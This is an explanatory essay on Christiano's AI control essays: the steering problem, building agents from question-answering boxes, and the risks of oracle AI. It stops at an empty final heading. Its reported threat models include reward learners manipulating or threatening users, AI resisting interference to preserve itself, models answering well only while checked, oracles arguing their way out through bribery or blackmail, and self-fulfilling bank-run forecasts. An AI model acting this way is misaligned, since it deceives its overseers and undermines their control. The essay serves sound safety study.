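# AI control and the steering problem: building safe systems from oracles, predictors and learners

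## What is AI control, and what is the steering problem?

AI control is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term in this sense from about 2014, including in the title of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a collection of about forty essays. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported the collection with a grant. Several of the essays address a question he named the steering problem. If AI research produces a computer that can answer questions, make predictions, or learn from experience as well as a person can, how could anyone use that ability to build a system that serves its users?

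### Basic vocabulary

Christiano treats each ability as a black box, a component that people use knowing only what goes in, what comes out, and a promise about how good the output will be. He calls this promise a contract. Almost everyone who owns a pocket calculator uses it as a black box. They know which keys to press and trust the answer, though few could explain the circuit.

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. A predictor takes a sequence of observations and gives the likely next one, as when a phone's keyboard suggests the next word. A learner gets better with experience. In supervised learning, it learns from examples that come with the right answer or a score, as when a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as junk. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries things without being given the right answers and receives a reward, a number that is higher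 for results the trainers like. A dog learns what "sit" means from biscuits in much the same way. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the technique as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones.

The overseer is the person, or group, whose judgment supplies those labels and rewards, or whose wishes the system must follow.

### Control as a gap

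*Scalable AI control* gives a more exact definition. Christiano compares how well AI systems can contribute to our values with how well they can pursue other values, and defines control as making the gap between the two as small as possible. There is no gap if an AI is too weak to be useful to anyone, or if it is very capable but serves its users as well as it could serve any other purpose. The problem arises when people build an ability that works for some purposes but not for their own.

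His everyday example is a reinforcement learner with a reward button. The user asks for things and presses the button when satisfied, which works well while the learner is weak. But suppose the learner is a world-class party planner, far too skilled for the user to judge its plans. It will produce the plan that *looks* best to the user, because that plan earns the reward, but the result may not be the best party. Manipulating, deceiving or threatening the user might also get the button pressed. If the same learner instead needed income from parties to pay for its own physical security, so that its rewards kept coming, it would put its full skill into throwing the most profitable party it could. The gap is the difference between that party and the one it would plan for the user.

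Christiano expects such a gap because engineers may become especially good at building systems that pursue a signal from their own experience, such as reward, and systems that pursue a goal simple enough to write down. If human values can't be expressed in either form, the most capable systems will optimise substitutes for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended.

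Christiano's definition is complicated by the fact that some values may be harder to satisfy than others, whatever tools are available. Even with perfect control of AI, a just society would be harder to achieve than a large pile of bricks. So Christiano proposes comparing performance on intermediate goals that very different values share. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual examples, which are acquiring resources, preserving oneself and resisting interference. If AI can gather resources as well for a charity as for a company bent on growth, there is no gap on this measure.

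The terminology has since shifted. Christiano took "the control problem" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but had switched to "alignment" by the time of *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), after some people expressed concern about the older phrase. The two terms differ slightly in meaning. The control problem is about coping with an AI that might have different preferences from its operator, so locking the AI in a very secure box counts as an attempt to solve it. Alignment means avoiding that difference in the first place, by building an AI that is *trying* to do what its operator wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, such as buying apples for an operator who prefers oranges because it thought the operator wanted apples. And as Uuk and colleagues point out, an unaligned system can still be under control if other safety measures are good enough. Today researchers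 mostly use "AI control" for measures meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on such measures, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat this usage as recent. Christiano's essays use the older, broader sense.

### The steering problem

Most AI research tries to reproduce human abilities. In *The steering problem*, Christiano (2014) thought that researchers paid too little attention to a companion question, which is how people would use such abilities once they had them. His steering problem is whether someone with only black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". He later restated the question more loosely, in *The state of the steering problem*, as how to use whatever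 powerful capabilities are available to engineer a system that is both efficient and aligned with human interests. He then republished a shortened version of the 2014 text as *The Steering Problem* (2018).

He put it this way because he wanted a question that was exact and still about the big picture. In the short post announcing *The steering problem*, he complains that work on AI safety tends to begin with a broad, vague question ("How can we make an AI do good things?") and then move quickly to a narrow, exact one, such as what kind of reasoning process can trust itself. Most of the intellectual work happens in that narrowing, and most of the mistakes can happen there too.

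Christiano thinks usefulness is different in kind from other abilities in which machines could reach human level, such as prediction, planning and reasoning. People can define good prediction clearly, because they can compare forecasts with outcomes, and they can define good planning and reasoning in a similar way. With unlimited computing power, machines could do all three today, but they still couldn't be made as useful as possible, because nobody can say exactly what that means. People do recognise usefulness easily enough in one another. A capable person who wants to help can work without supervision, produce results that don't need a second check, and pursue an aim that nobody has precisely defined.

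### Running a conference

Christiano gives the example of an AI whose job is to run an academic conference. The AI is as capable as anyone could wish, but telling it what to do is difficult.

The organisers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good or bad, but the AI would have no reason to protect anything they left out. They want many different things, such as strong talks that aren't all on one subject, chances for newcomers to meet the well-known names, and coffee that doesn't run out. Christiano thinks a complete specification would be very time-consuming to write and perhaps impossible.

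Or the AI could imitate people who have run successful conferences, but then it can never do better than they did. It probably won't even do as well unless someone conveys to it which features of their work mattered and why, which brings back the problem of specification. *Scalable AI control* gives a clearer example of this limit. A car that learns to drive by copying a human expert will also copy the expert's reaction time, so it will wait a few hundred milliseconds before responding to brake lights it has already detected. Better learning algorithms don't help, because they copy the delay more accurately too.

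The remaining option, which sounds closest to what everyone wants, is to have the AI maximise the participants' satisfaction. But a machine can only maximise satisfaction as somebody measures it. A thorough evaluation, with long interviews and a check on which collaborations came of the meeting, would make the conference much more expensive. With a superficial evaluation, the AI would optimise the conference for superficial measures. For example, if participants fill in a form after the closing dinner, the AI would probably concentrate on making that dinner excellent.

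People face all of these problems when they delegate to each other, and their remedy is to give the job to someone who cares how it turns out. The steering problem is how to write a program that could stand in for that person.

Christiano accepts that people can avoid the problem by making the decisions themselves and using AI only as an assistant while systems are still fairly limited, but he doubts that this will last. If a million people had to oversee a billion human-level machines, each would have a thousand to watch, and with a trillion machines each would have a million. Some decisions come too fast for people to oversee (he imagines engineers supervising the handling of individual Google searches), and some are too hard, as if a physics undergraduate had to supervise a team of world-class physicists. Oversight is even harder for decisions about how to think, such as what to look up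 and where to use computing time, because machines must make them constantly. He also expects that operations that run without human approval will tend to outcompete those that wait for it, unless people coordinate to prevent that and accept some short-term sacrifice.

### Hugh and his black boxes

To make the question precise, Christiano picks a particular person, Hugh, and asks for a program as useful as Hugh, built from black boxes as capable as Hugh. He looks for abilities that have an unambiguous definition of good performance and are "AI complete", meaning that a black box with human-level performance at them would be enough to reach human-level performance on a very wide range of other tasks. He gives three examples and an extreme case that he calls degenerate.

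| Ability | What the box does | When it counts as Hugh-level |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean question-answering | Takes a statement and returns a probability | Its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's |
| Online learning | Takes a run of labelled examples and guesses the label of the next item | After any run of examples, its next guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's |
| Embodied reinforcement learning | Acts in an environment and receives periodic rewards | After any run of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's |
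| Unlimited computation | Runs any algorithm in a single step | It is Hugh-level, in a sense, at every precisely stated task |

The question-answerer is allowed to be wrong even when Hugh is right, as long as nobody could have predicted the error. If people can tell in advance that Hugh does better on questions about elections, for example, then the question-answerer isn't Hugh-level. The questions may be in ordinary English (Christiano's example is whether a third party would win the US presidency in 2016) or about the output of a computer program.

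The reinforcement learner is meant to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ a number somewhat below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the same observations could arise in many different physical situations, the contract averages over them, weighting each situation by how probable *we* think it is. The contract doesn't specify what the rewards are for, so a box can satisfy it completely while serving whoever happens to control the reward.

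Hugh also gets a reasonably powerful computer, so that he can display a camera's raw binary data as a picture on a screen. Without the computer, he could not make sense of the data, and matching his performance on it would mean very little.

Christiano finds it unclear how to solve the steering problem even with an unlimited computer, which can do anything that someone can state precisely. So a shortage of computing power can't be the whole obstacle.

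The phrase "as useful as" still needs a definition. Let H be a box that simulates Hugh, or that consults a real Hugh who works remotely, and suppose that H takes as long to run as the Hugh-level boxes do. A project may use as many copies of H as its resources allow. A program P is as useful as Hugh for some purpose X if, for every project that uses H to accomplish X, people can efficiently convert the project into one that uses P instead. The new project shouldn't take much longer, use many more resources, need much more human labour or have significant extra side effects. Suppose a publisher wants a thousand manuals translated, and plans to use fifty copies of H to translate and ten to check the translations. P is as useful as Hugh for this purpose if people can efficiently convert that plan, and any other plan that uses H to translate the manuals, into one that uses P.

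One reader of the 2018 text asked why the definition bothers with projects at all. Why not just require that P can accomplish X? Christiano replied that computer scientists usually talk about usefulness this way, and for a reason: the bare fact that P *could* do the job is no help to someone who can't find out how. A conversion solves that, because anyone who knows how to do X with H then knows how to do it with P. (Computer scientists call this sort of conversion a reduction.)

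Another reader, Chantiel, questioned a looser part of the definition. Christiano defines usefulness for one purpose at a time, then says informally that a program is as useful as Hugh if it is as useful for the tasks people care most about. Chantiel's example was a program that slightly improves the music Chantiel listens to but ruins comedy, which Chantiel cares about less. The ban on significant side effects addresses much of this concern, since ruining comedy would be a significant side effect, but it doesn't settle which tasks should count as the ones people care most about.

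"Well-motivated" has two readings. The easier one ignores motives and requires the program to be as useful as Hugh *whoever Hugh is*, so long as the boxes match his abilities. If the program is as useful as every person with those abilities, it is as useful as the most helpful of them, so nobody has to define helpfulness. The other reading relies on the ordinary understanding that a well-motivated Hugh wants to help the user's project succeed.

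Finally, better boxes should give a better program. However capable Hugh is, the program should match him if the boxes do. This requirement rules out any design that merely copies a fixed human model, for the same reason that the imitation driver stays slow. Past human level there is no Hugh to compare with, so Christiano uses a rougher standard. The system should work towards its owner's interests nearly as effectively as the best goal-directed system that anyone could build from the same abilities. *Scalable AI control* describes the same gap in effectiveness.

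### Why start before the abilities exist?

None of these boxes existed in 2014, and Christiano admits that working out what to do with them could feel like "planning the celebration before the victory". He does so anyway mainly because what's easy to do with a technology shapes what a society ends up doing. He thinks people who had human-level abilities in a box could probably design autonomous corporations that maximise growth very effectively, because growth is easy to define. If the boxes cost less than human staff, such firms could displace ordinary ones. The world might fill up with machines devoted to building bigger factories and better widgets, regardless of what people value for its own sake. Machine intelligence could also become entrenched in a way other technologies don't. A profit-maximising corporation might spread around the world, pay people to protect it, make well-crafted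 moral appeals for equal treatment and campaign to change policy. It might bring large benefits at first but be impossible to remove later, when it no longer served anyone.

He also argues that steering is probably much easier than building AI, but that it could turn out to be surprisingly hard, and it would be good to find that out early because extra researchers can't always make up for lost years. The field was nearly empty, with perhaps a thousand to ten thousand times as much basic AI research as work directly relevant to steering, so a newcomer could expect quick progress. He also thinks the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants is basic enough to deserve some theory, even without an application.

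AI progress might also surprise everyone. Christiano thought researchers probably wouldn't reproduce human abilities in the next few decades, but he warned against trusting this forecast because fifteen years was already a fifth of the history of modern computing. Progress since then has supported his warning more than his forecast. By 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI developers were using their own models throughout their organisations, including to develop new models and automate safety evaluation.

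In *Scalable AI control* he guesses that things would turn out fine even if nobody did anything special about control, because by the time people can build AI that can do much at all, they will have learned to make it do what they want. He compares himself to an engineer designing safety features for a future car, who would be silly to stop work just because the finished car will obviously include all reasonable precautions.

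### Weak points

Christiano later identified two faults in his steering problem. It is imprecise, and it relies on neatly defined boxes that may not match the AI abilities people actually develop. For example, it doesn't quantify "much more expensive", and its standard for superhuman boxes is vague. He came to prefer starting from existing systems, which are fully specified, and asking which control methods would keep working as those systems improve. He calls such methods scalable.

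Real abilities might be richer or messier than the boxes, and the 2014 document tries to answer both possibilities. If they are richer, they might be easier to put to use. Christiano replies that nobody can yet name a machine ability, short of reproducing human behaviour exactly, that would make steering easy. He largely accepts the worry that real abilities will be messier, granting that many solutions will turn out not to apply and that all of them will be incomplete. He only denies that ideas developed for clean components must be worthless for messy ones. That seems right, but it's a modest claim, and it gives more reason to expect useful techniques than a solution.

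He also saw that "human-level" might refer to the brain's low-level functions, such as perception and intuition, rather than whole tasks like answering a question. One could model these functions with a box that learns as well as a person who spends only half a second on each example. He expected steering to be harder in this case, because a person's goals are hard to work out by looking at their brain, and a system built from brain-like parts might be just as unpredictable.

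Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in the comments on the 2018 version. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a solution for human-level boxes is enough only if weaker systems pose no great threat or the solution also works for them. Shah mostly accepted that weaker systems were unlikely to be very dangerous, but wondered why the essay didn't argue the point. The requirement that the program work for any Hugh partly addresses the worry, since a weaker box can be matched with a weaker Hugh. It helps less with a system that is superb at some things and poor at others, because there may be no person with the same mix of abilities.

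Another reader, Hoagy, asked whether a black-box Hugh could answer questions about his own thinking, which people do all the time to check that they are still pursuing the right aim. Hoagy suspected that AI might become powerful enough to be given wide responsibility before it could do this. Rafael Harth found it hard to connect the problem with the series of essays it was supposed to introduce. The steering problem starts with a finished system of human-level ability, while the method in those essays trains a system from scratch.

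The most serious complaint is about what an AI might be doing inside its box. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace (2019) argues that making a system useful is a different task from making it secure, and that AI needs to be secure because a system that isn't quite right may work against its owner instead of just breaking. Pace compares it to a prison that puts inmates to work. If the guards watch office block 17 and reward good work there, they'll get it, but any inmates who were digging a tunnel will dig it under block 18. A reply under the essay argues that it is better never to create such an adversary, which requires very low failure rates but not defences that can hold off something smarter than their builders.

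We can't decide between these views from a contract about the box's outputs, because the contract doesn't cover how the box produces them. When Christiano announced the steering problem, he conceded that it takes the abilities as given, while people might introduce unwanted goals in building them, by accident or because that was the easiest way to get the abilities. The longer he thought about steering, the easier it looked to him. This made him more hopeful about AI safety, but it also made him suspect that steering was a smaller part of the problem than he had first believed. He feared that the rest depended so closely on the particular techniques behind future AI that nobody could state it precisely without further assumptions.

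## How could a question-answering machine be turned into a useful agent?

A question-answering machine needs someone to ask it questions, but an agent has to act, perhaps thousands of times an hour, without a person to pose each one. Christiano's *Safe AI from question-answering*, published on Arbital, a website that hosted his essays on AI control, explains how to build an agent out of such a machine. Whenever the agent has to choose between actions, it asks the machine what the user would decide after thinking about the situation at great length. It then takes whichever action the machine rates as more likely to be the user's answer.

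### What the box can do

Christiano considers only yes/no questions and makes two assumptions. One is the contract from the steering problem, that the box's answers to any batch of questions are never predictably worse than a reference human's. Because this standard is relative to a human, the box may be unable to answer questions that people can't answer.

The other assumption is that the box understands a language at least as expressive as mathematical notation. Christiano works with the least convenient box that qualifies, a "math intuition module", which takes a mathematical assertion and returns a probability that it is true. The builders could more or less type the question into a box that understood English, but for this one they have to express "the user" and "at great length" in mathematics.

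People can sensibly assign a probability to a mathematical statement when they haven't done the calculation, even though the statement is already either true or false. For example, nobody will ever write out 3 to the power of a googol, plus one, but it must be even, because every power of 3 is odd. It is reasonable to put the chance that a particular digit near its middle is a 7 at about 10%. Christiano needs the box to assign probabilities like these to statements about a much stranger calculation.

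### Defining the user, the deliberation and the answer

The builders start by defining the user as a function that takes what the user sees or reads and returns what the user does. They record examples of the real person's behaviour and add a rule for choosing a function that fits them. One such rule is to take the shortest computer program that reproduces all the recordings. The recordings and the rule together pick out one function, which is enough for a formal definition, so the builders don't have to find the program, a search that would take far too long.

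The next step is to define the deliberation by specifying a simple interactive environment in which the user, now a mathematical object, thinks. The thinking may go on for a very long time. The imagined user might become smarter, develop new branches of science, simulate an entire civilisation, or work through the consequences of each possible decision in detail. All of this is defined but never happens, just as "the middle digits of 3 to the power of a googol" defines specific digits without anyone calculating them.

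Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of the organisation Orthogonal later tried to write out a plan of this kind in full, called question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI). According to *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, most of the critical mathematical details are in place. A real person receives a file of random text, thinks about it for a day and sends back a reply. The AI's goal then depends on what the person would have replied to a different file, then to a further file containing that reply, and so on. This chain can be any length, and each link is one fairly ordinary day for the person.

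In Christiano's version the deliberation ends when the user outputs a 0 or a 1, one for each action open to the AI. He lets the user choose on any basis, including a deep understanding of what the AI is thinking and why. To make the analysis tractable, though, he assumes a simple rule. The user gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks an action at random, with probabilities that differ by exactly as much as the utilities do:

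P(1) − P(0) = U(1) − U(0)

Here U(1) is the utility if the AI takes action 1 now and then carries on as it normally would, and U(0) is the same for action 0. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, P(1) is a half plus half the difference in utility. If U(1) is 0.62 and U(0) is 0.60, the user answers 1 with probability 51%. The AI acts on the more likely answer, so it takes action 1.

Christiano's stated reason for having the user answer at random, rather than name the better action, is simplicity, but the random rule also makes the AI sensitive to how much is at stake. Suppose the box assigns a 90% chance to action 1 being better by 0.01, and a 10% chance to it being worse by 0.5. If the user always named the better action, the box would predict the answer "action 1" with 90% probability and the AI would take that action, even though it is worse by 0.041 on average. Under the random rule,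 the box's probability for action 1 is just under 48%, so the AI takes action 0.

An agent that only chooses between 0 and 1 can still produce complex output, because people can write any message in binary. A long enough series of choices can amount to a letter or a set of engineering drawings. If the AI has a memory, the question must also describe its current state, and the AI needs further questions to decide how to update that state when it observes something new. The imagined user also has to average over all the situations the AI might be in, given that state. Christiano sets this complication aside.

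*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an earlier attempt to specify a goal precisely through what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing a process that would work out the right values instead of listing them. Christiano didn't think the result was an adequate solution to the control problem. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without *obviously* terrible consequences.

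Asking about each action leaves more to the user than fixing a goal in advance would. The imagined user could even tell the AI to rewrite its own code, so people who adopt the procedure don't have to settle many philosophical questions beforehand, including whether utilities have an upper limit. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano argues that people can leave decision theory to AI as well. Someone who wants an AI to choose the action with the best expected result still has to say what it means to suppose that the AI takes an action, and philosophers disagree about that. Christiano argues that the process of reflection can work this out too.

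### The theorem

Let A be the AI just described, and let B be any other AI that could do the same job. Suppose that the user follows the simple random rule, and that running B gives a higher expected utility than running A, as the user would judge after deliberating. Then, on some distribution of questions, B is more likely than A to match the imagined user's answer. Anyone can draw questions from this distribution by running B and randomly picking one of the questions that come up.

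The proof hands over the decisions from A to B one at a time. Suppose the job takes n decisions, and write V₀ for the utility if A makes all of them, V₁ if B makes the first and A the rest, and so on up to Vₙ, where B makes them all. Now take decision number k. B has made every decision before it, and A will make every decision after it. If A and B would choose the same action here, they are equally likely to be right, and handing over the decision changes nothing. If they would choose differently, B's choice leads to Vₖ and A's leads to Vₖ₋₁. The user's rule turns that difference in utility into a difference in probability:

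P(B is right) − P(A is right) = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁

Adding this up over all the decisions gives (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁). In this telescoping sum, each utility in the middle is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only Vₙ − V₀, B's total advantage. So B's chance of being right on a randomly picked question is higher by (Vₙ − V₀)/n, which is positive if B does the job better.

For example, a weekend trip might involve choosing a train, a hotel and dinner. The trip is worth 0.50 if A makes all three choices, 0.52 if B chooses only the train, 0.60 if B chooses the train and the hotel, and 0.62 if B makes all three.

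| Decision | Utility if A makes it | Utility if B makes it | Chance A is right | Chance B is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Hotel | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Dinner | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

In each row, B has already made the decisions above and A will make the ones below. The differences add up to 0.12, which is how much better B's trip is. Averaged over the three questions, B's probability of being right is 0.04 higher. If B had chosen a worse restaurant than A, the last difference would be negative, but the total would still equal B's overall advantage.

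Christiano concludes that the design makes, in some sense, the best possible use of the box. Nobody can get a better outcome without a better question-answerer, provided the deliberation captures what the user values. The argument also works if B is a person, such as Hugh, the reference human. Suppose Hugh could do the job better than A by making the same yes/no decisions himself. Then we would expect him to be right more often than the box on the questions that came up, which the contract rules out. A is therefore at least as useful as Hugh by the standard of the user's deliberated judgment, which is very nearly what the steering problem requires.

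### How exact the contract has to be

The division by n also means that the contract leaves almost no room for error. Suppose that, on some batches of questions, Hugh correctly answers one more question in every ten million than the box does. Nobody would notice the difference, but an AI that makes a million decisions could then do worse than Hugh by as much as 0.1, a tenth of the scale from worst to best. That loss might build up over many decisions or come from a single one that the box got badly wrong.

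In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano acknowledges that all his proposed solutions assume that a trained system's errors are very small, or come mostly at the beginning, or that no small set of decisions can determine the outcome. One open problem he lists is how to design systems that could survive a modest number of failures at the worst possible moments. He also points out that many AIs might fail at the same moment.

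The theorem also only ranks A against other AIs by the imagined user's standard, so it doesn't help if that standard is wrong. Christiano likewise says that the quality of the proposal depends on the model of the user and the quality of the deliberation. The theorem also treats each answer as either right or wrong, and leaves open whether an oracle's answers could be dangerous in themselves.

### Nobody can run the deliberation

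The one major problem he sees is that people can't check whether they have defined the deliberation sensibly, because they can never carry it out. Programmers normally discover a bad specification by running it and looking at the result, which is impossible here. The theorem can't help expose a mistake either. It gives people a way to collect questions that a better AI would answer better, but nobody can mark the answers, because marking them would require the output of the deliberation.

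The builders could test a short version by having a volunteer spend a week in the environment. They would learn whether the instructions were clear and whether people could work there at all. The test seems worth doing, but it would give them little evidence about what the same person would conclude after the equivalent of ten thousand years.

The imagined user might also behave strangely, because their experiences are completely unlike everyday life. In Christiano's example, the user becomes convinced that they are in a simulation and starts behaving erratically. The builders recorded a person in ordinary circumstances, but the definition depends on what that person would do in circumstances nobody has ever been in. Two functions could match every recording and still predict completely different behavior in those circumstances. The short links in Leake and Persson's chain make each day less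 strange, though a person who opened a file full of notes from earlier copies of themselves might still conclude that they were in a simulation.

Christiano's earlier *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) suggests that the definition of the user could go wrong in a more sinister way. It considers attempts to define a person by the simplest program that fits their behaviour. If the universe follows short, deterministic laws, that program may describe the whole universe without isolating the person. Worse, another agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person and controlling what they experience, which would let it shape the evidence the definition relies on. Specific fixes may deal with some versions of the problem, but it doesn't look readily solvable in general. These scenarios may be far-fetched, but the definition has to handle even far-fetched cases because nobody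 can test it.

If the deliberation goes wrong, the AI would carry on even if it were clever enough to notice. The construction uses human judgment only through its outputs, so the imagined user's final answer is correct by definition. Christiano concedes in *The state of the steering problem* that an AI of this type might "know" that people are making a mistake and still not care. He would like an AI to look at *why* a person reached a judgment and work out what they really wanted, but he doesn't know what algorithm could identify which of their statements were errors, even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time.

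Some philosophers would object even to a deliberation that went well. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. He argues that people can give different hypothetical selves' conclusions different degrees of authority, and that no hypothetical self can tell someone what to value unless that person lets it. If that's right, builders who choose an environment for the deliberation are choosing for the user which hypothetical self to obey, rather than discovering the user's values.

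The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that Christiano founded, later pursued a related idea that leaves more of the thinking to living people. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the hope that AI will give people the time and safety to work out what they want, while keeping their options open. Every proposal the reply's writer had seen for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to them. Christiano's construction might not replace it, because a sensible imagined user might well tell the AI to leave the big questions to the people it serves. But this depends on the imagined user being sensible, which nobody can check.

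### No examples to learn from

Modern AI systems learn from examples, but builders can't collect examples of the deliberation's results if nobody can run it. They could instead try transfer learning, which means training a box on questions with known answers and hoping that its skill carries over to the questions that matter. This often works between similar tasks, but Christiano says that here it "may or may not occur in practice".

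Later work gives a specific reason to doubt it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that ARC published in 2021, says that a sufficiently powerful model can probably tell whether a question could plausibly appear in its training set. If the model reaches its answers by reasoning about how to score well in training, it may generalise very badly to questions that could never appear there, which include every question about the full deliberation. Similarly, *Notes on Learning the Prior* warns that a model that makes good predictions only as a means to some other goal may stop making them once it predicts that nobody can penalise it any more, although it is still able to. Neither work reports a model doing this with questions about a user's deliberation, so the risk is theoretical, but the contract assumes that it won't happen.

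The lack of examples adds to Christiano's doubt that real AI will resemble his neatly defined boxes. Many approaches to AI find strategies that work well in practice and then exploit them, but here there are no practical results to learn from. This motivates him to look for designs that people can train on the same kind of problem they want solved.

### Would failure be harmless?

Christiano finds these problems troubling but doesn't consider them deal-breakers. He thinks that if the system failed, it would probably fail harmlessly, by not working, and that it is more likely to succeed than to fail malignantly. He gives no argument for this opinion.

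There is a fairly good argument for part of it. Suppose the box has no idea what the imagined user would conclude. Its probabilities then hover around 50%, and the AI's decisions are little better than coin flips. An AI that writes emails by flipping coins produces gibberish, and its owner switches it off. To do serious harm on purpose, the AI would have to get thousands of decisions wrong in the same direction, all in the service of one bad plan, and plain ignorance is very unlikely to produce that. (How harmless gibberish is depends on the job, of course. Random decisions are a nuisance in an email program and a disaster in the control room of a power station.)

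But the argument only covers ignorance. If an outside agent controls the function that the builders defined as "the user", the wrong answers could all serve that agent's plan. A trained box with its own goal could also answer well while people could check its answers, then give answers that served the goal once they couldn't. And the imagined user might think for ten thousand years and coherently arrive at values that would horrify the real user. The AI would then pursue those values as effectively as the box allowed, even if the box answered every question correctly and the theorem held.

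## Is a machine that only answers questions safe?

People consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so the answers affect the world even if nothing else about the machine does. An oracle looks like the safest form that a very capable AI could take because it can't move money, send emails or operate machinery, and people decide what to do with its answers.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

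In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares oracles with two other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own, possibly pursuing very long-range goals. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to that part of the book, Bostrom thinks a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle. If people would have to lock a genie up tightly, they might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions. But he also says each kind could more or less do the work of the others. For example, if people build whatever an oracle's blueprints describe, they have given it much of a genie's power.

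Oracles also have a practical attraction. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* recommends a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen. An outside auditor might be able to check that rule, whereas it is much harder to say how much impact would make an autonomous agent too dangerous.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined various ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties, even though an oracle only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) described the central difficulty with a deliberately pessimistic model. In this model, the oracle gets its highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises reward will give such an answer, whatever the question. It might use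 bribery, blackmail or a show of kindness, or give harmless-looking answers whose side effects together lead to its release.

Nobody knows how easily a machine could manipulate a careful reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which the person playing the oracle surprisingly often talked a supervisor into letting it out. They assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

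### A forecast that causes a bank run

An oracle can influence events even if escape is not one of its goals. Scoring its answers for accuracy is enough to cause this if an answer can change the outcome it predicts.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is above 50%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Otherwise they leave their money in, and it fails with probability 0.20. The outcome is scored as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome.

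| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Two of these forecasts are self-consistent, meaning they are still correct after people read them. The oracle could honestly publish either one. But the forecast of 95% has a much lower expected loss, because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict than a calm one. An oracle that minimizes expected loss will therefore publish that forecast and cause the run.

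The result holds under the logarithmic score as well as squared error. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the expected loss is about 0.20 for the run and 0.50 for the calm bank. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about AI that only predicts, which may effectively get to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. People could tell the oracle to choose the better outcome, but then they would have to define "better". *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that they were using an oracle to avoid that problem.

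A good score may not even require a self-consistent forecast. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting anything other than their real beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption and give their own example of a bank run. If the published probability is p, the actual probability is

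f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because the second term is zero at each of them. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected loss of 0.09. If the oracle instead forecasts a 100% chance of a run, the actual probability rises to 94.6%. That forecast is too high, but its expected loss is 0.054, lower than that of any self-consistent forecast.

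Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. They simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. For yes/no questions, people can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

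### Would training produce an oracle that does this?

All of these calculations assume that something selects forecasts for the scores they eventually earn. Ordinary training doesn't obviously do this, because it treats the recorded outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind settles on a self-consistent forecast, which depends on the starting point, among other things. At the bank with two self-consistent forecasts, an oracle that started at 30% would end up at 20%, while one that started at 70% would end up at 95% and still cause a run, though only because of where it started.

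Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which deliberate selection could come back:

- The model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either because someone built it to or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets might keep the models with the best records, which favours models that make the world easier to predict.
- A model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once people use it in a setting where it has some.
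- Developers might stop using today's gradual method of adjusting models.

The danger also depends on which forecasts a model can find. *Predicting perverse donors* considers predictions that lead people to do things they would not otherwise have thought of. Such a prediction is a problem only if it is more self-confirming than the mundane alternatives and the AI explores widely enough to find it. An ordinary forecasting program probably never would, but a system much better than people at search might.

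### Evidence from people and language models

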